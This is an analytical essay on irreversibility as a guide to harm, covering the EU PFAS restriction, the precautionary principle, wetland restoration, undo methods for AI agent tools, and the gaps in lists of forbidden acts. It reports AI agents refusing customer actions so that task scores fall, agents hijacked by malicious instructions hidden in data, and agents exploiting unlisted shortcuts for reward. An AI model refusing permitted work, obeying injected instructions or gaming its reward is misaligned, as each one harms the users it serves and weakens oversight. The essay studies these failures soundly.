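A substance is very bioaccumulative if its bioconcentration factor in aquatic species is above 5,000, meaning its concentration in the animals is more than 5,000 times that in the surrounding water. The German environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, justifies strict precautions for these substances on the grounds that nobody can predict their long-term risk or remedy their effects after release.

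Some scientists think a chemical's persistence should by itself be reason enough for concern. *Environmentally Safe and Just Pharmacy* summarizes a 2019 argument by Cousins and colleagues that releasing highly persistent chemicals makes both known and unknown effects increasingly probable. Once someone identifies an effect, reversing the contamination could take decades or longer.

Suppose factories release two substances, each at a rate of one tonne a year. The first has a half-life of 60 days, so the amount in the environment levels off at about 0.24 tonnes. The second never breaks down, so the amount reaches 30 tonnes after 30 years, about 127 times as much. If the factories then stop, almost all of the first substance disappears within a year, while all 30 tonnes of the second remain.

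*Is Persistence a Hazard?* (Scheringer and Cousins, 2026) argues that a chemical's persistence, or slow breakdown, is as much a property of the chemical as its toxicity, because it comes from the structure of the molecule. Risk assessors usually separate toxicity from exposure, and treat exposure as something they can control by managing how people use the chemical. But persistence makes exposure longer, higher and more widespread. Since nearly every organic chemical is toxic at some dose, rising exposure makes it more likely that many people will eventually receive a harmful dose.

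They also argue that regulators tend to underestimate the toxicity of persistent chemicals for decades. Early users thought PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, were safe because they had little immediate toxicity, but PCBs later proved to affect brain development and hormones. In 2002, West Virginia's drinking water guideline allowed 150 micrograms per litre of PFOA, a PFAS chemical. The US Environmental Protection Agency has since set a limit of 4 nanograms per litre, 37,500 times lower.

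These examples show that the pattern can occur, but not how common it is. PCBs and PFOA are well known because they turned out to be harmful. To estimate how well persistence predicts harm, we would also need to count the persistent chemicals that people studied for just as long without finding serious effects.

A common objection is that sand, water and nitrogen are persistent too. Scheringer and Cousins reply that their argument concerns non-polymer organic chemicals, which can interfere with living processes because cells take them up. They accept that persistence is a concern only in combination with adverse effects. *The PFAS Conundrum* goes further, arguing that persistence is a physical and chemical property and that a chemical is hazardous only if it also accumulates in organisms and is toxic at relevant concentrations.

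The duration model supports part of each position. Persistence multiplies a chemical's yearly damage, but toxic potency varies over many orders of magnitude, as Scheringer and Cousins themselves write. In the example above, if the short-lived substance were 1,000 times as toxic per tonne, it would still be doing more damage after 30 years, and the lasting substance would take about 237 years of steady releases to catch up. Persistence is therefore a better guide for choosing between chemicals of unknown or similar toxicity than between one known to be mild and one known to be potent.

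The legal threshold for persistence is also far from permanence. A substance with a half-life of 61 days in water counts as very persistent, but less than 2% of it would be left after a year. The bioaccumulation criterion narrows the category to substances that build up in animals, where they can reach harmful levels even if there is little in the water. But a regulator who relies on the vPvB label alone treats a substance that lasts for months the same as one that lasts for centuries.

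Testing for persistence also takes work. Tolls (2022), in *Making persistence assessment work*, notes that about 8,600 substances are registered under REACH and asks whether there are enough experts to assess those that might need it. He works for Henkel, which makes detergents and adhesives, so he has an interest in lighter requirements, but a shortage of assessors would be a problem for regulators regardless of his interest.

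### The European restriction on PFAS

The EU's proposed restriction on PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) is the largest current test of persistence as a ground for regulation. Manufacturers use these chemicals in raincoats, food packaging, non-stick pans and many industrial products because they repel water and grease. Their carbon-fluorine bonds are so strong that some PFAS do not break down at all in the environment. According to *Short-chain perfluoroalkyl acids*, every molecule of these PFAS that people release stays in the environment, so exposure cannot be reversed.

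The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) puts the number of PFAS at about 10,000, of which companies make and use more than 1,400. dpa-AFX's *EU-Behörde schlägt neue Regeln für Ewigkeitschemikalien vor* (2026) reports from the auditors' findings that companies have not registered most of them, so the EU has little information about their possible dangers. A proxy is meant for cases like this, in which regulators know much more about how long these chemicals last than about what most of them do.

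In January 2023, authorities in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed an almost complete ban on PFAS as a group. The proposal left out a few subgroups that fit the chemical definition but break down fully, according to Mondaq's *RAC And Draft SEAC Opinions Support REACH PFAS Restriction With Targeted Derogations* (2026). So it covered substances based on their persistence rather than on evidence about each one.

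Two committees of the European Chemicals Agency then assessed it. The Committee for Risk Assessment supported a full restriction in March 2026, estimating that this could cut emissions by about 96% over 30 years, as Mondaq's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026) reports. The committee acknowledged only limited evidence that fluoropolymers, a subgroup of PFAS, move through the environment, accumulate in organisms or are toxic. But it noted that making and disposing of them releases other PFAS. These releases matter because Scheringer and Cousins's argument does not directly cover polymers.

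The Committee for Socio-Economic Analysis adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026. It supports a ban on PFAS as a group, with exemptions for uses where a ban would do society more harm than good. Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026) reports that most uses would have to end after 18 months, while some exemptions would last 6.5 or 13.5 years. The committee did not assess eight sectors in detail, including military uses and printing, and recommends a temporary exemption for them until they have been assessed.

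The restriction was not yet law in early December 2026. The European Commission now has to draft it, and the member states have to vote on it. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the text is due in early 2027 and that industry groups are lobbying for more exemptions.

This proposal would restrict persistent chemicals by default and use an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits to decide the exceptions. This fits the condition that people should lose little by waiting. People can easily go without PFAS in a pizza box, but a patient may have no alternative to a medical device that contains them.

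Delaying the restriction also has lasting effects, because emissions continue in the meantime and add to a stock of PFAS that hardly shrinks. According to Boursorama, several governments cite a Commission estimate that stopping PFAS releases at their source would save €110 billion by 2040, whereas treating polluted water would cost more than €1,000 billion. At that cost, much of the pollution may be permanent in practice, even where engineers know how to remove it.

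### What "irreversible" means in the precautionary principle

The best-known legal statement linking irreversibility with uncertainty is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations agreement on environment and development. Its central sentence, which Boyer-Kassem quotes in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, applies to threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Governments facing such a threat may not put off cost-effective measures to protect the environment just because the science is not fully certain.

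This wording is fairly modest. It rules out one excuse for delay without requiring governments to act, and it applies only to cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement, another common formulation, is much broader. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, whether or not the harm would be serious or irreversible.

The Rio Declaration refers to "serious or irreversible damage". Read literally, this includes irreversible damage that isn't serious, such as filling in a small pond. The declaration also doesn't explain what makes damage irreversible. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein identifies two ideas behind the word, option value and the idea that some goods have no substitute. He thinks the first best fits climate change and the second the extinction of species.

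These ideas can lead to different decisions. Suppose botanists have finished studying a rare plant in the river authority's valley and expect to learn nothing more about it. Waiting then has no quasi-option value, but the plant is still irreplaceable, so the case for protecting it under the second idea is as strong as before. The duration model doesn't capture this kind of loss well, because it puts every harm on a single scale.

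Sunstein bases his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle on the first idea. Under this principle, governments should pay a premium to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while they gather information. He finds the idea of option value implicit in US statutes such as the National Environmental Policy Act. The duration model gives a rough limit on the premium. In the example of a year's delay, that limit was 1.67 times the yearly damage.

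Without such a limit, the principle can block every option. Sunstein describes the principle as requiring regulation even before it is clear that the risks are serious. He objects that both regulation and inaction carry risks, so a strong version forbids the steps it requires. For example, a regulator that approves a new drug may expose patients to fatal side effects, but one that withholds it may let other patients die for lack of treatment, so either decision may cause irreversible harm.

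A rule against risking irreversible harm forbids every available option when the mere possibility of such harm is enough to rule an option out, the rule applies to inaction as well as action, and every option carries that possibility. Suppose a river authority is considering a dam that would protect a town downstream from floods. Building the dam might wipe out a rare plant, and people might drown without it. The rule would forbid both choices.

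The authority could decide by comparing the two risks, as Posner's formula does for the two parties in a lawsuit. Or it could look for an option that avoids both, such as putting up temporary flood barriers while botanists survey other sites for the plant. The cost of the barriers would be the premium, worth paying only if the survey had a reasonable chance of changing the decision.

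## When irreversibility is a poor guide to harm

Someone who knows that an effect is irreversible knows how long it will last, but not how severe it is or whether it is harmful. Irreversibility is therefore a safe proxy for harm only under three conditions, each of which can fail: permanent and temporary harms do similar damage each year, blocking a good proposal does little harm, and people correctly judge what they can undo.

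### Severe harms that end

Suppose the police arrest the wrong man, and he spends a year in prison before a court frees him. His arrest would pass a test of reversibility, because the prison could release him at any time.

In the duration model, a detention that does damage of 40 a year, lasts one year and costs 2 to put right causes a loss of

40 × 1 + 2 = 42,

or about 41 with discounting, compared with 33 for a permanent harm of 1 a year. A regulator who blocks only permanent harms would therefore prevent the smaller loss and permit the larger one.

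A harm can be this large without lasting a year. A month of pain at a rate of 480 a year does as much harm as the year in prison, even if the patient then recovers completely.

A mild harm can also cause a loss this large if it affects enough people. Suppose a housing office uses a faulty scoring rule that puts 40 families too low on its waiting list, and each family loses 1 a year. The office could correct the rule in an afternoon. But each family sees only its own place on the list, so nobody may notice the pattern for a long time. If the error lasts five years, the loss is about 187.

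Every act uses up time that nobody can get back. So even if we call these harms irreversible because nobody can give the man his year back, we still have to ask how bad the year was.

A better reply is that severe harms often leave something permanent behind. The man may lose his job, his home or his health, and a careful assessor would look for these effects before calling the detention reversible. The assessor would then miss fewer harms, but would still miss the harm to the patient who recovers completely. Treating compensation as equivalent to restoration makes the problem worse, because a government that pays people for wrongful imprisonment could then claim that it can undo the imprisonment.

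Ecosystems also suffer losses while they recover. Suppose a marsh normally supports 100 pairs of birds, pollution reduces them to 20, and the population then grows back steadily over 30 years. The marsh averages 40 pairs below normal during that time, so it loses 1,200 pair-years even though it recovers completely.

*Anthropogenic ecosystem disturbance and the recovery debt* (Moreno-Mateos, Barbier and colleagues, 2017) estimated the losses ecosystems suffer while recovering from human disturbance, using data from 3,035 sampling plots around the world. Recovering ecosystems had a 46–51% lower abundance of plants and animals than undisturbed ones, and 27–33% less diversity. These ranges are probably less exact than they look, because the underlying studies differed greatly and 79% of the measurements lacked the information needed to judge their precision. Even if all of these ecosystems eventually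 recover, that will not undo the losses in the meantime.

### Permanent changes that do good

The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, after a vaccination campaign whose organizers wanted its effect to be permanent. A regulator who flagged every permanent change would have flagged the campaign, and eradication would have counted as a loss under a measure based on the number of states people can no longer reach.

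False alarms like this are damaging because permanent benefits add up over time just as permanent harms do. At a discount rate of 3%, a permanent benefit of 1 a year has a present value of about 33, so blocking it is as bad as allowing a permanent harm of 1 a year.

In the earlier example, a regulator blocked 50 proposals with permanent effects. Five were harmful, and blocking them avoided losses of 167, but the calculation gave no value to the other 45. If each of those would have brought a permanent benefit of b a year, the regulator gave up 45 × b/0.03 = 1,500b. Blocking all 50 therefore does more harm than good if b is above about 0.11, even though each harmful proposal would have done damage of 1 a year.

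The proxy is most defensible as a reason to investigate an action rather than forbid it. If the regulator delays all 50 proposals for a year, and research reveals half of the harmful ones, the delay avoids losses of about 83 and gives up benefits of about 45b, so it is worthwhile as long as b is below about 1.85. But delay can also cause permanent losses. Each further year of smallpox would have killed people the campaign could have saved.

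People are also better off without some options. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold samples of the smallpox virus, so somebody could bring the disease back. Kreps's condition that a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one doesn't apply here, because other people could use this option to do harm.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, provide some evidence about what happens when a system refuses actions it cannot undo. They tested AI agents on simulated customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. A person first writes down how each of the agent's tools can be undone and how much is lost in the process. Before the agent acts, the system uses these entries to look for a sequence of steps that would reverse the action. It gives each step a score from 0 to 1, takes the lowest score, and refuses the action if this is below 0.8. For example, the system allows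 a booking if cancelling it would lose 10% of its value (a score of 0.9), but refuses it if cancelling would lose 30% (a score of 0.7).

Kang and colleagues tried this with six AI models in three kinds of customer service. The average task score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and service. For airlines, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models. For retail, it fell for five of the six, in one case from 0.455 to 0.213.

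One possible explanation is that retail customers often want the change that the system refuses to make. But the task score mostly measures whether the agent did what the customer needed, not how much harm the system prevented. Kang and colleagues also note that they can't separate the effect of looking for a way to undo each action from the effect of making the agents more cautious in general. The results show that refusing irreversible actions can lower the task score, but not whether preventing harm was worth the lower score.

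### Small steps that add up

Several reversible steps can together cause an irreversible loss. *The tyranny of small decisions* (Kahn, 1966) examines how this happens in markets. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), Kahn considers a hundred consumers whose separate choices together produce one large market decision, which they might have voted against if asked.

For example, the residents of a town might usually drive and take the train only when snow closes the roads. Each can easily go back to the train the next day. But if too few people buy tickets, the railway will close the line, and then nobody can travel when it snows.

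A threshold makes this kind of harm easy to miss. Suppose the river authority issues farmers permits to take water and can cancel any permit at the end of the season. If the farmers take too much, the fish will die out permanently. The authority knows that one of the first hundred permits will trigger this, and it considers each equally likely to be the one. It refuses any permit that has at least a 2% chance of killing off the fish.

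If the fish have survived so far, the chance that permit number n will kill them off is 1/(101 − n).

| Permit | Chance that this permit kills off the fish | Chance of losing the fish by this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00% | 1% |
| 10th | 1.10% | 10% |
| 25th | 1.32% | 25% |
| 50th | 1.96% | 50% |
| 51st | 2.00% (refused) | – |

The authority approves the first 50 permits because each one looks safe, but together they have a 50% chance of destroying the fishery.

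This assumes that the authority finds out immediately whether the fish have survived. If the fish take many years to disappear, the authority learns nothing from one permit to the next. Each permit then has a 1% chance of being the fatal one, so the authority approves all 100 and is certain to lose the fish.

Reversing many steps can also be harder than reversing one. A farmer who loses a permit can buy hay from the neighbours, but if fifty farmers lose their permits in the same season, there may be no hay to buy.

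The authority could avoid the problem by comparing the river with its condition before the first permit and setting a limit on the total risk. With a limit of 5%, it would issue five permits. This works because one authority issues all the permits, whereas Kahn's consumers each decide for themselves and none can set a limit for the rest.

A test that covers several steps can still miss losses that add up if it scores only the worst step. In POLAR, a plan with one step that loses 10% scores 0.9, and so does a plan with fifty such steps.

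### How well people restore ecosystems

So far, we have assumed that people know which changes they can undo. Ecological restoration is a good test of this assumption, because people have spent heavily on it and ecologists have measured the results. *Structural and Functional Loss in Restored Wetland Ecosystems* (Moreno-Mateos, Power and colleagues, 2012) reports that North Americans spent over $70 billion in 20 years trying to restore more than 3 million hectares of wetland.

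One analysis combined 124 studies that compared 621 restored or newly created wetlands with 556 reference wetlands, which were usually nearby and less disturbed. The results depended on what the studies measured.

| Feature | Recovery compared with reference wetlands | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Water levels and flooding | Recovered immediately | Followed for only 10–15 years |
| Vertebrates | Similar within 5 years | Several age groups |
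| Plants | Statistically similar after about 30 years, but lower on average | Several age groups |
| Carbon stored in soil | 50% lower after 20 years | 21 wetlands |
| Plant and animal life overall | 77% of the reference level even after 100 years | 3 sites at the oldest age |
| Storage and cycling of carbon and nutrients | 74% of the reference level after 50–100 years | 7 wetlands |

The estimates of the remaining deficits, 23% and 26%, are based on very few old sites, and almost half of all the data came from wetlands less than five years old, so the long-term averages are uncertain. The evidence that soil carbon recovers slowly is somewhat stronger.

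Recovery also varied widely around the averages. Wetlands connected to rivers or tides recovered within about 20 to 30 years, whereas those in cold climates had not recovered after 50. Moreno-Mateos and colleagues could not tell whether the slower wetlands would eventually recover or had settled into a different state.

Even a partial deficit matters if it is permanent. If the repair in the duration model leaves 23% of the damage in place forever, the loss rises from 3 to about 10. A regulator who assumed full recovery would underestimate the harm by more than two-thirds.

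Other research is more hopeful. Jones and Schmitz (2009), in *Rapid Recovery of Damaged Ecosystems*, reviewed 240 studies of many kinds of ecosystem and concluded that recovery can be much faster than the centuries or millennia that others had feared. According to Moreno-Mateos and colleagues, average recovery times in that review ranged from about 10 to 40 years. But these averages cover only the measurements that had recovered, about half of the total, so they leave out the cases that matter most to someone worried about permanent loss.

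Later reviews suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the site. *Restoration Enhances Wetland Biodiversity and Ecosystem Service Supply, but Results Are Context-Dependent* (Meli, Rey Benayas and colleagues, 2014) bases the conclusion in its title on 70 experimental studies. *A Global Review of Salt Marsh Restoration* (De Lauretis, De Battisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 492 measurements from 34 studies and found that most methods produced marshes that, on average, matched natural ones.

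Restored marshes can match natural ones on average even if the typical restored marsh hasn't recovered. On the scale used, a marsh with half the normal plant density and another with twice the normal density average out to normal. Individual results varied widely, and planting alone left species composition at only about 35% of the natural level. Older restored marshes were no closer to natural ones than younger marshes were, and recent projects came no closer than earlier ones. This is some evidence that the poor results in older studies aren't simply due to outdated methods, although most of the projects were less than ten years old.

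The results for fens, which are peatlands fed partly by groundwater, are worse. *Rewetting does not return drained fen peatlands to their old selves* (Kreyling, Tanneberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 243 near-natural fens with 320 that people had drained and later rewetted. Vegetation fell outside the normal range in 63% of the rewetted fens, and water levels did in 20%. Fens either recovered soon after rewetting or showed no general trend towards recovery over about three decades.

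People can completely reverse an action without reversing its effects. For example, draining a fen makes the peat decompose and become denser, and the ground sinks. When engineers later block the drains, the water returns to a lower surface and often floods it, and tall reeds and grasses crowd out the mosses and smaller plants.

It is also hard to know when an ecosystem has recovered. *Hydromorphological Restoration of Streams Does Not Ensure the Recovery of Ecosystem Functioning* (Haase, Allen and colleagues, 2026) drew on 66 studies of streams with restored channels, banks or flow. Plants and animals generally responded well, but the restored streams still took up less nitrate than natural ones. Haase and colleagues conclude that the return of a stream's wildlife doesn't show that its functions have recovered. The evidence was too uncertain to show that the two systematically differ, so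 each has to be measured directly.

### Undo commands

We might expect software to be different, since computers can store exact copies. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classified 536 tools that AI agents can use to work with files, databases and online services. They drafted the labels with AI help. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 and rated 148 of them.

| Class | Meaning | Draft labels, all 536 tools | Draft labels, sample of 150 | Sufi's ratings |
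|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | 333 | 34 | 29 |
| R1 | Can be restored exactly | 31 | 31 | 2 |
| R2 | Can be compensated for at a limited cost | 18 | 18 | 26 |
| R3 | Hard to recover | 39 | 33 | 26 |
| R4 | Irreversible | 115 | 34 | 65 |

Sufi's rating matched the draft's in 75 cases, was higher (less reversible) in 67, and was lower in six. The draft labelled 31 of the sampled tools as exactly restorable, but Sufi gave only two tools that rating.

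This suggests that the draft was too optimistic, but it is weak evidence. Waghmare and Sufi built the scheme, and the review was neither independent nor blinded. For 139 of the 148 ratings, Sufi approved an AI's proposals in batches. The sample also included every tool in the two middle classes, R1 and R2, which are probably the hardest to judge. The rate of disagreement therefore doesn't apply to all 536 tools. Some disagreements were about what to count, such as whether an outsider might have noticed a change.

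The experiments are more convincing because they tested whether particular undo methods worked. In one, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited the same file, and the experimenters restored a copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the colleague's work in all eight tests. A method that merged the versions kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added, although the database then looked exactly as it had at the start.

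These failures come from using the starting state as the baseline. If the agent had done nothing, the colleague's work would still exist, so a successful recovery should undo the agent's mistake and keep what other people have done since.

Whether people can undo an action may also depend on small details. The experimenters closed and reopened browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Text in a simple box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. These tests used artificial files and a few programs, so they show that undo methods can fail but not how often they do.

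Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use a similar classification to study what happens when a user changes their mind while an agent is working. They prove that if an earlier action conflicts with the new instructions, the agent incurs some cost if it can only compensate for the action, and cannot fully satisfy the instructions if the action is irreversible. As they note, this follows directly from their definitions, so its usefulness depends on how well the actions are classified. They give creating a file as an example of an exactly reversible action, because the agent can delete the file. But if a colleague has since written in it, deleting it destroys the colleague's work.

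### Disclosure, and who is able to restore

Deleting a message doesn't erase what its readers know or the copies they have made. Suppose 100 people read a message before its author deletes it, and each has an independent 5% chance of saving it or telling someone else. The chance that none of them does is 0.6%.

Waghmare and Sufi count any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Both classifications are reasonable for some messages. A correction may be enough if an email gave the wrong meeting time, but it won't help if the email contained a patient's medical records.

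The harm from a disclosure depends on whether readers can still use what they learned. A hospital that accidentally publishes a password can make that knowledge useless by changing the password, but it can't change a patient's diagnosis. Treating all disclosure as irreversible is correct, since readers keep the knowledge either way, but it puts an email about lunch in the same category as a leak of medical records.

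Whether an action is reversible also depends on who is trying to reverse it. An administrator with access to backups may be able to restore a deleted folder in minutes, while the employee who deleted it cannot restore it without help. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as exactly restorable only if whoever took it already has the authority to restore the earlier state without help.

People harmed by a reversible decision often lack the authority to reverse it. A prisoner can't release himself, and families on a housing list can't change the rule used to score them. If the people who do have the authority don't know or don't care about the harm, it may last as long as an irreversible one.

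Recovery usually requires several things to go right. Suppose someone has to notice the mistake before the backup expires, the backup has to be complete, and the person who finds the mistake must have the permission and the skill to restore the backup. If each of the four conditions holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, recovery succeeds only 66% of the time. In the duration model, this raises the expected loss from 3 to about 13.

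### Severity, sequences and tests of recovery

The most useful correction is to estimate roughly how much good or harm an effect does each year, as well as how long it will last.

| Effect | Decision by irreversibility alone | Loss with severity included |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent harm of 1 a year | Flag | 33 |
| Temporary harm of 1 a year | Pass | 3 |
| Temporary harm of 40 a year | Pass | 42 |
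| Permanent benefit of 1 a year | Flag | −33 |

This requires some judgement about harm, but the estimate can be very rough. In this example, the assessor only has to tell an inconvenience from something like a year in prison.

Severity should supplement irreversibility, not replace it. Waghmare and Sufi examined records of AI agents that had followed malicious instructions hidden in their data, and traced 29 successful attacks to a particular action. Requiring approval only before high-severity actions would have triggered a request in 9 of these cases, compared with 18 if approval had been required before any change to stored data or other systems.

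Their own check would have asked in all 29 cases, because it also depends on what the agent did earlier. Once an agent has read some data, the check treats any later step that could send data to an outsider as irreversible, unless a person has approved the destination. The 11 extra cases all depend on treating a web page request as a possible disclosure, since an agent can put private information in the request. Reading data and requesting a page each look harmless alone, but together they can leak the data.

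This check would also have interrupted a lot of harmless work, asking for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 ordinary tasks, compared with 1,895 times for the rule about changes. Only 119 of the 770 ordinary tasks that the agents originally completed successfully would have run without interruption. People who receive this many requests may start approving them without reading them. These figures come from applying the rules to old records of a single AI model, so they don't show how people would respond or how much harm the check would prevent.

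People should also test recovery before they rely on it. For software, this means restoring a saved copy in a separate place and checking that it is complete and would not erase anyone's later work. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme lets an agent treat a change as restorable from a saved copy only if the system first confirms that the copy exists. When the experimenters made saving impossible, the system treated the edit as irreversible and withheld it.

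For a wetland, the equivalent would be to require a developer to finish restoring one site before destroying another. The regulator would have to choose carefully what to measure, because a survey of birds and other vertebrates might show full recovery after five years even though the soil could still be decades away from storing a normal amount of carbon.

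## Why lists of forbidden actions leave gaps

An assessor who considers only reversibility may approve of wrongfully imprisoning someone for a year. A law against wrongful imprisonment rules this out, and an official can apply it without estimating how long the effects will last. But a list of forbidden actions permits whatever it omits. Its drafters may have failed to foresee a harm, or the harm may depend on the circumstances and not on the type of act. People may also switch from a listed act to an unlisted one.

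### How harm gets past a list

The law protecting the river authority's valley forbids mines, logging and hotels, because those were the threats lawmakers knew about. They can add dams to the list after somebody builds one, but adding a threat after the harm works well only if people can repair the damage. In the duration model, a temporary harm caused a loss of 3 and a permanent one a loss of 33. Suppose a list has 20 gaps, and lawmakers close each gap after the first harm that gets through it. The total loss is 60 if all the harms are temporary and 660 if all are permanent.

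Foresight doesn't help much when the same act is sometimes harmful and sometimes not. Suppose the authority opens a sluice gate 200 times a year, and on four of those occasions the water washes away fish eggs. A list that forbids opening the gate prevents 196 harmless openings, while a list that omits it allows all four harmful ones. The authority could write a more detailed rule, such as one against opening the gate at night in the spawning season. But each yes-or-no circumstance doubles the number of cases to consider, so ten circumstances give 1,024 cases for a single act.

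Substitution is worse than either of these problems because it directs people towards the gaps. Suppose there are 400 ways to cause some harm and a list forbids 380 of them. A way chosen at random has a 5% chance of being permitted, but someone who looks for a permitted way will find one every time.

Even a limited search is usually enough, as the table shows.

| Harmful routes left off the list | Chance of finding one by picking at random | By checking 50 routes | By checking all 400 |
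|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 94% | 100% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 49% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 12.5% | 100% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Closing 15 of the 20 gaps prevents three-quarters of the accidental harm but none of the harm from people who search thoroughly for a gap. Someone who tests the list by sampling typical behaviour will therefore think it is much safer than it is.

The table assumes that all the routes are equally convenient. In practice, an incomplete list can still deter people, because the remaining routes may cost more than they are worth. Suppose that the 20 unlisted routes would cost a polluter an extra 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and that polluting is worth 10.5. Banning the ten cheapest would then be enough to make polluting unprofitable, even though the other ten would still be legal. So anyone writing a list who expects substitution should start with the cheapest alternatives to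 the banned action, which may not be the most common ones.

People can substitute one harm for another without intending any. A manufacturer that loses an ingredient wants a replacement that behaves the same way in the product. An artificial agent that searches for the highest reward will likewise use an unlisted shortcut if it scores better than the permitted methods.

### Drugs, plastics and nerve agents

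*New psychoactive substances* are drugs that imitate the effects of controlled drugs but are not on the international lists. The United Kingdom banned one of them, mephedrone, in April 2010, together with a family of related chemicals. Dealers soon began selling naphyrone, a chemical relative that fell just outside the legal description of the family, and the government banned that in July. The European Union's drugs agency recorded 101 new substances in 2014, or about two a week, which is too many for a legislature to investigate and ban one at a time.

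Some governments responded by banning larger groups of substances. China, for example, placed all fentanyl-related substances under control in May 2019. Nitazenes, which are potent opioids with a different chemical structure, began to spread in Europe and North America around the same time. The timing is consistent with a shift from one group to the other, but doesn't prove it.

Ireland in 2010 and the United Kingdom in 2016 went further and passed blanket bans. The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act bans supplying almost anything that people will take for its effect on their mental state, with exemptions for alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. This closed the gap for drugs with new structures, because a new drug sells only if it has the effect the law covers. Shops largely stopped selling these drugs openly, but street dealers broke the law and took over some of the trade.

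Bisphenol A (BPA) is used in hard plastics and in the coating on till receipts. The EU banned it from baby bottles in 2011 because of concern about its effects on hormones, and from January 2020 limited it to 0.02% by weight in receipt paper. Many paper manufacturers switched to bisphenol S, a closely related chemical. In January 2023, the European Chemicals Agency added bisphenol S to its list of substances of very high concern because it can damage fertility and disrupt hormones.

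Replacing a banned chemical with a close relative can be worse than choosing a replacement at random. Because the two chemicals are similar, the switch requires the fewest changes to the product, but the relative is also more likely than an unrelated chemical to share the banned one's toxicity. In December 2024, the EU banned BPA from most materials that touch food and extended the ban to other bisphenols that it has officially classified as hazardous. Manufacturers can still switch to a bisphenol that the EU has not yet classified.

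The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, avoids making its prohibition depend on a list. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees it. Article II, in the text that OPCW publishes, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes. Every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless

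- somebody intends it for a permitted purpose, and
- its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose.

The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. This test of purpose, called the *general purpose criterion*, covers any chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not the treaty's annexes name it, as OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains. For example, a waterworks may keep a cylinder of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the cylinder becomes a chemical weapon if its owner intends to gas people with it. Intentions are easy to hide, but inspectors can check the condition about type and quantity. A small waterworks would struggle to justify holding a thousand tonnes of chlorine, for instance.

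The treaty's definition covers severe harms even when they are temporary. It includes a chemical that knocks people out for an hour and leaves them unhurt, which a test of reversibility would allow.

The treaty's lists, called schedules, identify chemicals for declaration and inspection. In the text reproduced by the Parliament of Canada, the annex states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

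The Novichok nerve agents show how a list can leave a gap. On 4 March 2018, somebody used one of them in Salisbury, England, and a second exposure followed in nearby Amesbury on 30 June. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that the exposures led to loss of life and that the chemical was not listed in any schedule. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals in October 2018. The OPCW's Executive Council recommended the change in January 2019, but one country objected, so the decision went to a conference of all the member states, which adopted the change on 27 November.

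According to the magazine Chemistry World, this was the first time members had added chemicals to the schedules since the treaty took effect. The changes came into force on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2020), 600 days after the proposal and 27 months after the attack. If the schedules had defined what was forbidden, these agents would have been legal until then.

The new entries describe families of chemicals, fixing the core of the molecule and letting the attached carbon chains vary in length, so a chemist can't make an unlisted agent just by adding a carbon atom to a chain. But later in 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny, apparently with an agent that contained a different kind of chemical branch. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control* reports that the updated lists didn't include this agent, though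 the treaty already prohibited it. The gap mattered for inspections and export controls, which rely on the lists.

There is no sign that the attackers in either case chose an agent because it was unlisted, so these cases are better evidence that lists fall behind than that lists cause attackers to switch to unlisted agents. The general purpose criterion didn't prevent the attacks either, but it removed any argument that they were legal.

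### Alternatives to listing what is forbidden

One alternative is to permit only the actions on a list. Anything the list's writers failed to foresee is then forbidden, so their oversights block harmless actions instead of allowing harmful ones. Drug regulation works roughly this way, since a company can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it.

Suppose people attempt 400 harmful acts and 1,000 harmless ones. A list of forbidden acts includes 380 of the harmful ones, while a list of permitted acts includes 600 of the harmless ones. If nobody changes their plans, the list of forbidden acts lets through 20 harmful acts, and the list of permitted acts blocks 400 harmless ones. The list of permitted acts is better only if a harmful act does more than 20 times as much harm as a harmless act does good. But if everyone whose harmful act is forbidden switches to a harmful act that isn't on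 the list, all 400 harmful attempts succeed. The list of permitted acts is then better if a harmful act does more harm than a harmless one does good.

Computer scientists have considered similar lists for artificial agents, where an agent may change only the things its designer has listed. An agent in an ordinary house would need permission to open doors, move chairs, flatten carpets and so on, and a designer who forgot one of these could leave it unable to do its job. It could ask its user about a few unlisted changes, but not about thousands. A penalty for every unlisted change would also encourage the agent to interfere, as in the sushi gridworld. A useful refinement is to specify the direction of each change, so that the agent may mend a broken vase but not break an intact one.

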